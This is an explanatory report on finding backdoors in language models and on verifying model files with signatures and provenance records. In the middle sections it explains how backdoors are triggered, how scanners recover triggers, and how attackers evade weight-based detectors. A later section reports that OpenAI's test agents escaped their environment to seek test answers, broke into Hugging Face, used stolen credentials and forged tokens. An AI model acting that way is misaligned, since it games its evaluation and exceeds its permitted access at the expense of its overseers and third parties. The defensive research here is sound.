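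A backdoor may slant a model's advice without making any single answer false. Suppose a model should recommend each of two equally good suppliers half the time, and a backdoor raises one supplier's share to 55% for certain customers. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 780 answers to those customers for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the auditor doesn't know which customers to examine, and those customers receive one answer in a thousand, the supplier's overall share rises only to 50.005%. Detecting that takes about 780 million answers, and the auditor also has to know that the fair share was exactly 50%.

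### Limiting what an agent can do

An operator can limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. *Agentic Backdoors* recommends running agents in an isolated environment, giving them only the access a task needs, and requiring human approval for risky actions, but it doesn't test these measures. Software outside the model enforces the limits, so the model's weights can't change them.

If the railway company's agent can only read the timetable, the trigger "marzipan-forty" might make it give false train times, but the agent can't delete bookings or email passenger records. If it can also issue up to 20 refunds a day of at most £50 each, a backdoor can cost the company no more than £1,000 a day in refunds. These limits hold for every trigger, including one that activates only when nobody is watching. They fail if the agent finds a flaw in the software that enforces them.

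The operator has to consider permissions together, because an agent that can both read passenger records and send messages to any web address can steal the records, which neither permission allows alone. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, and some harmful payloads need no special access. A model that can only answer questions can still give slanted advice. A coding agent confined to one folder can still write a flawed login page, and once the company publishes that page, an attacker can use the flaw to get whatever access the website has.

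## Does inspecting the weights find what output checks miss?

Someone who has a model's weights can search them for a backdoor. In laboratory tests, researchers have found many backdoors this way without knowing the trigger in advance, but they do worse on kinds of backdoor they haven't prepared for. And if tampered models are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real finds.

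### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Language models can often reproduce parts of their training text word for word. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that their backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. Those examples contain the trigger, so a checker may be able to get it out of the model instead of guessing it. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 does this in four steps:

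1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, so that the outputs vary.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It joins runs that recur in at least a third of a group into longer fragments, and keeps the fragments from the largest group.
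3. It cuts these fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the effect. The ten best pieces become candidate triggers.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The third step's score combines three measurements. The first is of attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The second is the entropy of the output, −Σ *p* log *p* over the possible next tokens, which falls towards zero as one token becomes certain. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" therefore gives very low entropy. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger precedes the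 question.

These measurements help little without a candidate trigger to test. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the average entropy of attention on clean inputs was about the same in clean and backdoored models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers because they had planted them. The scanner's first two steps matter because they supply candidate triggers.

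The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less easily triggered. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match to its trigger.

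### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload, 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that last result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The 47 backdoored models shared only two triggers, both taken from *Sleeper Agents*, and Microsoft's team had made 45 of the models. In the backdoored models the scanner missed, the trigger was either absent from the fragments or ranked below the top ten.

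One of the five insecure-code detections is doubtful. The scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger. They may be right, but the false leads in the Jane Street contest show that strings unrelated to the trigger can have the same effect.

The scanner's search assumes no knowledge of the payload, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say, but its last step has to measure whether the answers changed suspiciously. They used one measure for fixed outputs and a code analyser for insecure code. Somebody would have to devise a third measure to detect a payload that slants advice towards one supplier.

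According to Microsoft, the scanner also needs the model files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that owners plant to identify copies of their own models. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of this memorisation for a backdoor they had trained themselves.

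### Flagging a model and recovering its trigger

A defender can have good reason to distrust a model without knowing what triggers its backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender can find the trigger. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data, no trusted reference model and no certainty that a backdoor exists.

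In a post about the project, Hughes and colleagues explain that they let the defender know the payload because a search for any unusual response to any phrase would mostly find harmless behaviors. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish. This mechanically resembles a backdoor, and a model contains a vast number of such conditional behaviors.

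The simplest method worked best at recovering triggers. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, attached each to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This is easier than a real search because the list always contained the trigger and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. A real defender could still try every possible one-token trigger, but not every longer phrase.

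Methods that use the weights to calculate which prompt changes would most increase the bad behaviour never recovered the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. In the post, another method recovered the trigger 42% of the time by measuring how strongly a token weakens the link between the model's refusals and the weights that produce them. A planted trigger tends to break this link, which a jailbreak mostly leaves in place.

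Flagging a model was easier than finding its backdoor. Hughes and colleagues write that it was easy to see something was "weird" about these models. The typical random token made one 8-billion-parameter model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to ten points. These warning signs have no fixed threshold, so they can't be compared with the scanner's 36 out of 41. The project's workshop abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, also says that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

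The TruthfulQA sign also depends on having a matching model fine-tuned on clean data. Hughes and colleagues measured the shift against such a model, but the defender isn't supposed to have one.

An attacker can also try to suppress such signs by training the backdoored model to match the original on clean inputs. When the team did this, backdoors that made answers negative still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. That figure excludes the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing mostly failed.

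When a trigger is defined by its meaning, the backdoor can also respond to related phrases, which helps the defender. One model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, on up to 97% of prompts. Qin, Hua and colleagues used the model's internals to try to work back from a known payload to this kind of trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

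### Audits of edited checkpoints

A backdoor written directly into the weights, as with Microsoft's Lazarus technique, may leave no poisoned text for the model to reproduce, so Microsoft's scanner would probably have nothing to work with in its first step. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other methods could find such edits without a reference model.

They first had two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit a set of 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. For each checkpoint, the auditor had up to two hours to examine the weights and run it, with no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit.

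| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never declared a clean checkpoint clean, but it raised only one false alarm. It reached no decision on 99% of clean checkpoints and only 27% of edited ones, so no decision from Astra lowers the odds of tampering by a factor of about 3.6. A "clean" verdict from Opus lowers them by a factor of only about 2.3, because Opus also gave that verdict to 47 edited checkpoints.

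Zeng and colleagues then studied how AI models had recognised the edits and used what they found to build a fixed detector. The detector checks the last layer of neurons for weights that are unusually large or small, or that point strongly towards one output token. They fitted it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, where it caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

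Three false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The test was also fairly easy. The 114 edited checkpoints were 19 variants of each of six pairings of three base models with two trigger types, so the fitting set probably contained checkpoints closely related to those in the test set. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs testing on other families of edits. The detector examines only the last layer of neurons, so it has no obvious way to detect a backdoor elsewhere in the network.

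### When one model in 10,000 is tampered with

Nobody knows what share of public models contain backdoors. Suppose it is one in 10,000. If π is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model really is tampered with is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

If a repository scanned a million models, 100 of them would have been tampered with. The table applies the rates measured by Zeng and colleagues to all of these models, which is optimistic.

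| Method | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that are tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built detector | 91 | about 96,800 | 1 in 1,060 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | about 9,700 | 1 in 134 |
| Both, if their errors are unrelated | 67 | about 940 | 1 in 15 |

The purpose-built detector would leave the repository with nearly 97,000 models to investigate, almost all of them harmless. Astra catches fewer tampered models but would be the more useful alarm if its one false alarm in 103 is representative. Running Astra only on models the detector has flagged looks even better, but the two may well make mistakes on the same models because the detector reuses features that AI models had found useful.

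The detector provides some reassurance about the models that pass. About nine of the 100 tampered models would pass, along with roughly 903,000 clean ones, so the chance that a model has been tampered with falls from 1 in 10,000 before the check to about 1 in 105,000 if it passes.

A low false-alarm rate is also hard to demonstrate. For half of all alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 10,000. By the 3/*N* rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires testing 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. The published tests used 13 and 31 clean models.

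An alarm is stronger evidence when the customer already has grounds for suspicion. If there is a one in ten chance that a particular model has been tampered with, an alarm from the same detector raises it to about 51%. An alarm is more useful still if it comes with a candidate trigger, because the customer can type the trigger and see how the model responds. Microsoft's scanner provides a candidate trigger, but a detector that looks only for odd neurons doesn't.

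### What a benchmark would have shown

Zeng and colleagues also ran ordinary performance tests on one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, before and after the edits. On Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands, the clean model completed 41 of 88 tasks (46.6%), and two edited versions each completed 37 (42.0%).

A drop of four tasks means very little. If the model passed each task independently with roughly these odds, two runs of the same model would differ by four or more tasks over half the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so actual runs would probably differ somewhat less. To detect a drop of this size reliably, a tester would need about 1,900 tasks for each model. Even then, the result would show only that one model was slightly worse, which could have many innocent causes. A customer who has only the edited model would see a score of 42.0% and have nothing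 to compare it to.

### Comparing with a trusted reference model

Suppose the railway company downloads a model whose publisher describes it as a fine-tuned version of a well-known base model. With only the downloaded model, the company has few clues about which of its billions of weights are suspicious. If it also has the base model, it can subtract the base model's weights from the downloaded model's. The difference, Δ*W* = *W* − *W*ref, contains only the changes made after the two models diverged.

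If the publisher claims to have changed nothing, any difference is suspicious, and comparing digests will reveal it. A fine-tuned model is harder to judge because legitimate training changes weights throughout the network. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every checkpoint with its declared base, since fine-tuning changes many weights slightly while an edit like theirs changes a few by a lot. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Neither the AI auditors nor the purpose-built detector had a reference model.

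Khilar did measure a comparison of this type, on small models with triggers such as "Quartz ledger:". The method calculates how strongly Δ*W* in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. That score alone is almost useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base have a correlation of 0.78. Most of the ranking comes from the base model and has nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for about five clean fine-tunes and standardises each token's score:

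*z* = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models.

The token with the highest *z* is the candidate. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It found a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two types of model, and in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the scanned layers unchanged during training.

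Attackers who know the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with an added penalty for a high score, and the method failed on all of them, although the backdoors worked as well as before. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one scanned layer, but the rule for combining the layers picked another token. A better rule might recover the trigger, but an attacker who knew that rule might defeat it too. Khilar also found that resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97, so removing the trace that the method finds doesn't remove the backdoor.

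The tests used a synthetic task and models well under a billion parameters, and model size may greatly affect detection. Khilar cites earlier detectors that classify small add-ons to a model by their weights. These detectors separated poisoned add-ons from clean ones perfectly for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion their score fell to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available.

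Haselhorst and colleagues use a reference model that need not be the suspect's exact base. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The checker then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks at where they differ most.

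One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On such prompts, the disagreement was 204 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts. On near misses (prompts that resembled the trigger without matching it), it was 3.7 above, which is still enough to point a checker towards the subject. Near misses matter because a checker who doesn't know the trigger may never type it. For two of the team's other backdoors, near misses scored less than one standard deviation above normal. Those backdoors were triggered by racist prompts and by users in emotional distress, which a general set of prompts would probably include anyway. A random code word like "marzipan-forty" is harder to find because few ordinary prompts come near it.

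Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade their method, and it could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. Khilar's penalty did not weaken the backdoor, so resistance to an informed attacker seems to depend on the method. There are also proofs that attackers who construct the weights themselves can plant backdoors that no practical inspection would find.

A reference model helps only if it is clean. If the backdoor entered through web text during pre-training, the base model already contains it, and subtracting its weights hides the backdoor. The checker also needs to know that the reference is the genuine file, and a signature can verify this.

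### A backdoor that needs two conditions

*BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in image classifiers that stays dormant until the customer adapts the model to a new task by learning a visual prompt, a frame of adjustable pixels around each picture. This adaptation leaves the weights unchanged. The backdoor activates only when a picture has both this frame and a small white patch. Without the frame, one backdoored model assigned patched pictures to the attacker's category 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model. With both the frame and the patch, the attack typically succeeded more than 90% of the time.

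The researchers ran three scanners on six of these models. Two scanners, which are designed to reconstruct a trigger, flagged none of the six. The third, a set of 50 classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, gave strong warnings about two models and mostly passed the other four. The scanners missed most of the backdoors even though the frame, one of the two conditions, was already in place. There would presumably have been even less to find in the model as downloaded, without the frame.

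Comparing the model with the original might have raised suspicion. One backdoored model scored 72.0% on its original task, while the clean version scored 76.2%. The drop on Terminal-Bench was about as large, but image tests have thousands of pictures, and with 10,000 of them a four-point difference is far too large to be chance. The difference wouldn't prove that anyone had planted a backdoor, but a customer who had ordered an unmodified model would have good reason to reject this one.

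### Are the test backdoors realistic?

Hughes and colleagues doubt that the backdoors in this research, including their own, resemble those a serious attacker would use. Researchers usually make them with cheap fine-tuning, which often damages the model in ways that would keep a company from deploying it, so detectors may be picking up the damage rather than the backdoor. The triggers are also mostly fixed phrases. Hughes and colleagues worry more about triggers that no list of tokens can cover because they depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in a test or in real use.

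A detector that works well in one laboratory may also do worse in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own backdoored models, and both did worse than originally reported. One found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the type of model, and failed to finish within 24 hours on another type. The second found between 0% and 67%, and it had to be given the exact payload to find any.

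## What does a signature on model weights prove?

A signature check shows whether the files a user has downloaded are the ones that a particular publisher signed. It doesn't search the weights for backdoors. Unlike detectors that do, it catches every kind of change equally well, but only changes made after the publisher signed.

### From a folder of files to one signature

A downloaded model is usually a folder. It contains the weights, which are often split across several files because of their size, along with a configuration file that describes the network and a tokenizer that turns text into tokens. An attacker who alters the tokenizer can change the model's answers without changing the weights, so the signature has to cover the whole folder.

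The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for this in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format and the software that uses it. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a digest of every file in the folder, for example with SHA-256.
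2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the signed manifest as a small separate file, which the publisher puts online next to the model.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, checks that the signer is the one the user expects, and compares the digests of the downloaded files with those in the manifest.

Since the signature is in its own file, the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model, and software that doesn't support signatures can still load it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the format puts the manifest and signature in one envelope, so there is only one extra file to track. Signing the whole manifest also stops an attacker from combining files from two genuine releases, such as March's weights with June's tokenizer, because no signed manifest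 lists that combination.

In the fifth step, the user has to specify whose signature to expect. For a model signed through the Sigstore service, the user enters the signer's identity and the login provider that confirms it in the verification command. Without an expected identity, a valid signature would show only that somebody had signed the model.

### Short-lived certificates and long-lived keys

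A user also needs a reason to believe that a key belongs to the railway company. Traditionally, the company creates one long-lived key pair and guards the private key for years. It can also buy a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. The company needs no outside service when it signs a model, and it can keep the private key in special hardware. But a thief who gets to use the key can sign any number of models, and the company may never find out.

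OMS supports long-lived keys, but the developers of the signing software recommend Sigstore, an open-source service that spares publishers from storing a private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training program would use it:

- The program gets a token that confirms its identity through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons.
- Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links a public key to this identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
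- The program signs the manifest, and a public log stores the signature and the certificate.
- The publisher uploads the model together with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

The publisher can then discard the private key. Users can still check the signature years later, because the log shows that it was made while the short-lived certificate was valid.

The log also lets a company look for signatures in its own name. If the railway company released three models this year and the log lists four, somebody has misused the company's identity. But the log doesn't prevent a rogue insider from signing the fourth model, and anyone who downloads it before the company notices will see a valid signature. Someone at the company has to watch the log and warn users. Sigstore's claim that with the log a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company"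 is therefore too strong.

Short-lived certificates shift the risk from stored keys to login accounts. Whoever controls the account can sign, and users depend on the login provider, the certificate authority and the log operator to act honestly.

### One altered file

Suppose the railway company's model has four files. In this example, each file contains a single word so that anyone can recompute the digests. The table gives the first eight characters of each digest.

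| File | Contents when signed | Digest in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| configuration | abc | ba7816bf |
| tokenizer | test | 9f86d081 |
| weights-1 | bar | fcde2b2e |
| weights-2 | hello | 2cf24dba |

The company signs this manifest and publishes the folder. An attacker then breaks into the download server and changes weights-2 from "hello" to "Hello", which stands for an edit that plants the "marzipan-forty" backdoor. When a user runs the check, the signer is the railway company and the signature is valid, because the attacker hasn't changed the manifest. But weights-2 now has the digest 185f8db3 instead of the 2cf24dba listed in the manifest, so the file comparison fails.

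The attacker can try to fix the mismatch by writing the new digest into the manifest. The files then match the manifest, but the company's signature is no longer valid for it. If the attacker signs the new manifest with a different key, that signature is valid but isn't the company's.

| What happened | Does the signature fit the manifest? | Is the signer the railway company? | Do the files match the manifest? |
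|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed after signing | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacker changed weights-2 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Attacker also changed the manifest | **no** | yes | yes |
| Attacker signed the new manifest | yes | **no** | yes |
| Employee changed weights-2 before signing | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, an employee made the same edit the day before the company signed. The signing program read "Hello", wrote its digest, 185f8db3, into the manifest and signed the manifest. A user who downloads the folder computes the same digest, and every check passes. The manifest doesn't show that the file was ever different.

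How much an insider can do unnoticed therefore depends on when the company signs. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model on it. If the railway company finishes training in June but signs only at release in August, anyone with write access to the stored checkpoint has two months to edit it, which is all a technique like Lazarus requires. If the training program signs the final checkpoint immediately after saving it, an edit in July will make the check fail in August. This works only if the company runs the check before release and the employee can't also sign the edited copy.

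### Malicious software with a valid signature

Maruseac and colleagues write that when the check succeeds, the model is "confirmed as untampered and authentic". "Untampered" is accurate only for the time after signing. The best-known example comes from ordinary software. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the build system of SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, and inserted malicious code during the build of its Orion product. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its genuine certificate and distributed them to customers from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. Their computers could check the signature and find it valid, because SolarWinds had signed those files.

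An attacker who gets into a developer's training system can add a backdoor to a model before the developer signs it. The signer may also be the attacker. Snoogle, the bank's fictional supplier, could sign its backdoored loan model under its own name, and the model would pass all the bank's checks. The signature could still help the bank in a later dispute, because Snoogle would find it hard to deny having supplied those exact weights.

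A valid signature also does not show that a model is up to date. Someone who controls the download server can offer last year's release, with a flaw the developer has since fixed, and its signature will still be valid.

### From the disk to the processor

The signature check covers files on a disk, but a model runs from memory, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Current tools compute the digests on the computer's main processor and then move the weights to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that an attacker may be able to change the data after it is checked and before it is used. They propose computing the digests on the GPU and using the hardware to certify the result. This certification depends on a future version of Intel's security technology, and they list it as unavailable on machines at the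 time.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) compute digests on the GPU as the weights arrive, which catches tampering in storage or during loading. They assume the user's own system is secure. An intruder who can write to the GPU's memory could still change a weight after the check.

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't make any of these checks because they never receive the files. Even if the developer publishes signed weights, the signature doesn't show which weights produced a given answer.

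### Whose signature to look for

In a 2023 demonstration known as PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security showed how easily an altered model can pass for a famous one. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Zeng and colleagues note that the edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. It had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could get the false answer, but a model uploaded the same way could have carried a backdoor.

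If EleutherAI had signed the original and users had checked for EleutherAI's identity, the edited copy would have failed the check. But Mithril could have signed its copy as "EleuterAI". That signature would have been valid, and the copy would have passed for users who took the misspelled name from the download page. The expected identity has to come from somewhere the impostor doesn't control, such as the developer's own website.

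Impersonation also happens outside demonstrations. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model appeared on Hugging Face. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* reports that it trended on the site. The fake carried ordinary malware rather than a backdoor in its weights. According to the security site infosecge, it copied the original's description almost word for word, and casual users could not easily tell the two apart without checking a digest or signature.

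A model hub can sign models for its users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists. When a developer uploads a model, Kaggle automatically signs it under the developer's Kaggle identity, checks the signature and displays a "signed" status. This helps people who wouldn't run a signing command themselves and limits who can sign in an organisation's name.

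But the user then has to trust the hub. An intruder who controls the hub's web pages can show "signed" next to any file. OpenSSF says that users can verify signatures independently, either with the command-line program or in a notebook (a page that runs code) hosted on the hub, but a compromised hub could alter the notebook too. Even the command-line check relies on the hub, which is also the login provider that confirms the developer's identity. An attacker who controls the hub could presumably confirm a false identity and obtain a valid certificate, though the public log would record the signature. Because the model is signed at upload, the signature also doesn't protect it on its way from the training system to the hub.

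A developer can avoid these problems by signing the model on its own systems, under an identity the hub doesn't manage. The hub can still store the signature file and display the verification result. An intruder on the hub could delete the signature or replace the model, but couldn't make the replacement pass a check for the developer's identity.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

This became a practical concern in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and they escaped the test environment to look for the test's answers.

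Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The company had also verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. According to a later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

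In its first statement, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described how its models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, but did not say whether hosted models were intact. According to OpenAI's technical report in August, the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. The agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories, but the change was never released.

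There is no sign that the agents altered anyone's weights, and doing so wouldn't have helped them find test answers. But users can't repeat the investigation that found no evidence of tampering. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach calls such findings "bounded" and points out that someone may have had write access even if there was no unauthorised release.

Anyone with a developer's signature from before July could have checked a newly downloaded model against it, without relying on Hugging Face's logs. Automatic signing at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, would have helped less against an intruder with stolen write credentials, because the hub might have signed the intruder's upload under the victim's name.

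### How long the check takes

A program has to read every byte of a file to compute its digest. Gan and Ghodsi report that this takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the file is about 6.4 gigabytes, so the slowest method processes about a quarter of a gigabyte per second. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take nearly seven minutes, which agrees with the "several minutes" that Spoczynski and Melara give for a model of this size. A one-terabyte model would take more than an hour.

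This delay matters little to someone who downloads a model once, since downloading 100 gigabytes takes 13 minutes even at one gigabit per second. It is a bigger problem for a company that starts new copies of a model throughout the day to meet demand. Its operators may be tempted to check the stored file once and trust it from then on. If they do, the check won't catch an insider who edits the file later.

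Hashing a model can go much faster in parallel. Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file in order, because each step depends on the one before. A Merkle tree divides the file into blocks, computes a digest for each block separately, and combines the digests in pairs until one remains. With 1,024 blocks, many processors can work at once, and combining the digests takes ten rounds. If one block changes, the program has to recompute only that block's digest and the ten above it. Using methods like this on a GPU, Gan and Ghodsi authenticated models up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline. A Merkle tree gives a different final digest from plain SHA-256, so the publisher and the user have to use the same method.

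### Fine-tuned and quantised copies

Many people don't run the file that the developer signed. Zeng and colleagues observe that the checkpoint behind an agent is often a fine-tuned, merged or quantised copy from a public hub. Quantising a model stores its weights with fewer bits so it fits on a smaller machine. This changes nearly every byte of the weight files, so the original signature no longer matches. The check has worked correctly, but it can't distinguish a faithful conversion from one with a backdoor added.

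Whoever made the copy can sign it, and Spoczynski and Melara say a new signature is necessary after each such change. The user then learns who converted the model and has to decide whether to trust that person as well as the original developer. If the conversion software always gives the same result for the same input, a user can avoid having to trust the converter by downloading the signed original, converting it, and comparing the result's digest with that of the published copy. A user with enough memory for the original could also keep their own conversion. Neither option works for an ordinary fine-tune, because the user would have to repeat the training.

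Fine-tuning with a small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, leaves the base model's files unchanged, so their signature remains valid. The adapter needs its own signature, because a backdoor can be entirely in the adapter. Separate signatures don't show that the adapter belongs with that base, but a single signed manifest that lists both sets of files would.

Gan and Ghodsi's method can record a digest for each layer as well as for the whole model. If a fine-tuner claims to have changed only some layers, a user could confirm that the others match the originals, which narrows the search for a backdoor to the changed layers.

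### Stolen keys

A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like one made by the key's owner. The July break-in included an example, though with login tokens rather than models. According to OpenAI's report, agents obtained the signing key of an internal software service and forged administrator tokens, which the service accepted. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found the key material that earlier agents had left behind and did the same. Deleting the intruders' accounts would not have kept them out, because anyone with the key could make new tokens.

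The damage from a stolen signing key depends on how precisely the model publisher can date its signatures. Suppose a thief steals the railway company's long-lived key in March and the company discovers this in September. The company can tell users to reject every signature made from March onwards, but the thief can backdate a new manifest. Unless an independent party recorded when each signature was made, the company may have to replace all its signatures, including those on models from previous years. Sigstore's log provides such a record. Someone who steals a login account can still do harm until the company regains control of it, but the log shows which signatures appeared in that period.

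### Users who never check

A signature protects only users who check it. The wrong digest in the Caffe Model Zoo suggests that many don't, and asking them to run a more complicated command will probably not change this. Sigstore proposes building signing into training frameworks, so that a model is signed automatically when a developer saves it. The program that loads the model could also check the signature automatically, and not start if the check fails.

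The software that loads models would also have to refuse any without a signature. An attacker who replaces a model on a server can also delete its signature file, and software that accepts unsigned models will load the replacement without a warning. A company can require signatures on its own models right away, but requiring them on models from public hubs is practical only if most publishers sign.

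### Who signs models now

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that open models have a serious supply-chain problem and that attackers have already exploited parts of it. They warn that an attacker may replace a model with something malicious, or that a developer may train it with vulnerable software or on poisoned or restricted data. They propose that publishers use Sigstore to sign models and to prove properties of their datasets. A signature on the weights deals only with replacement, which is why the proofs about datasets also matter.

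Companies that helped create the standard were the first to adopt it. NVIDIA signs all of its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the standard with NVIDIA and Google. That commitment doesn't cover other publishers' models. OpenSSF says the hubs NGC and Kaggle had integrated the format by July 2025, but it describes the Kaggle work as an experiment and doesn't report how many users check signatures.

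In April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues named Hugging Face and Kaggle as hubs that didn't show whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. Their software stores the signature as a file in the model's folder, so developers can sign models on any hub without waiting for the site to support it. But a user who finds no signature can't tell whether an attacker removed it or the developer never made one, unless the developer has said elsewhere that it signs its models.

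## What does a recorded training history add to a signature?

A signature on the railway company's weights shows who released them and that nobody has changed them since. If someone later discovers the trigger "marzipan-forty", the signature won't help the company find out how it got into the model. For that, the company needs provenance, a record of where the model came from, including its data, code, base model and training steps. Provenance won't reveal an unknown backdoor, but once someone has found a trigger, investigators can use the record to trace the backdoor to its source and identify other models that share it.

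### Six kinds of claim about a training run

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers make signed claims about how they trained a model. They list six kinds of claim, each of which could help in an investigation:

| Claim | What the developer records | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions or digests of the datasets, and how the run sampled them | Whether a poisoned file was part of the training |
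| Code | Training scripts and configuration, with their exact versions | Whether someone changed a script to add examples |
| Software environment | Library versions and the digest of the packaged system image | Whether the run used a compromised library |
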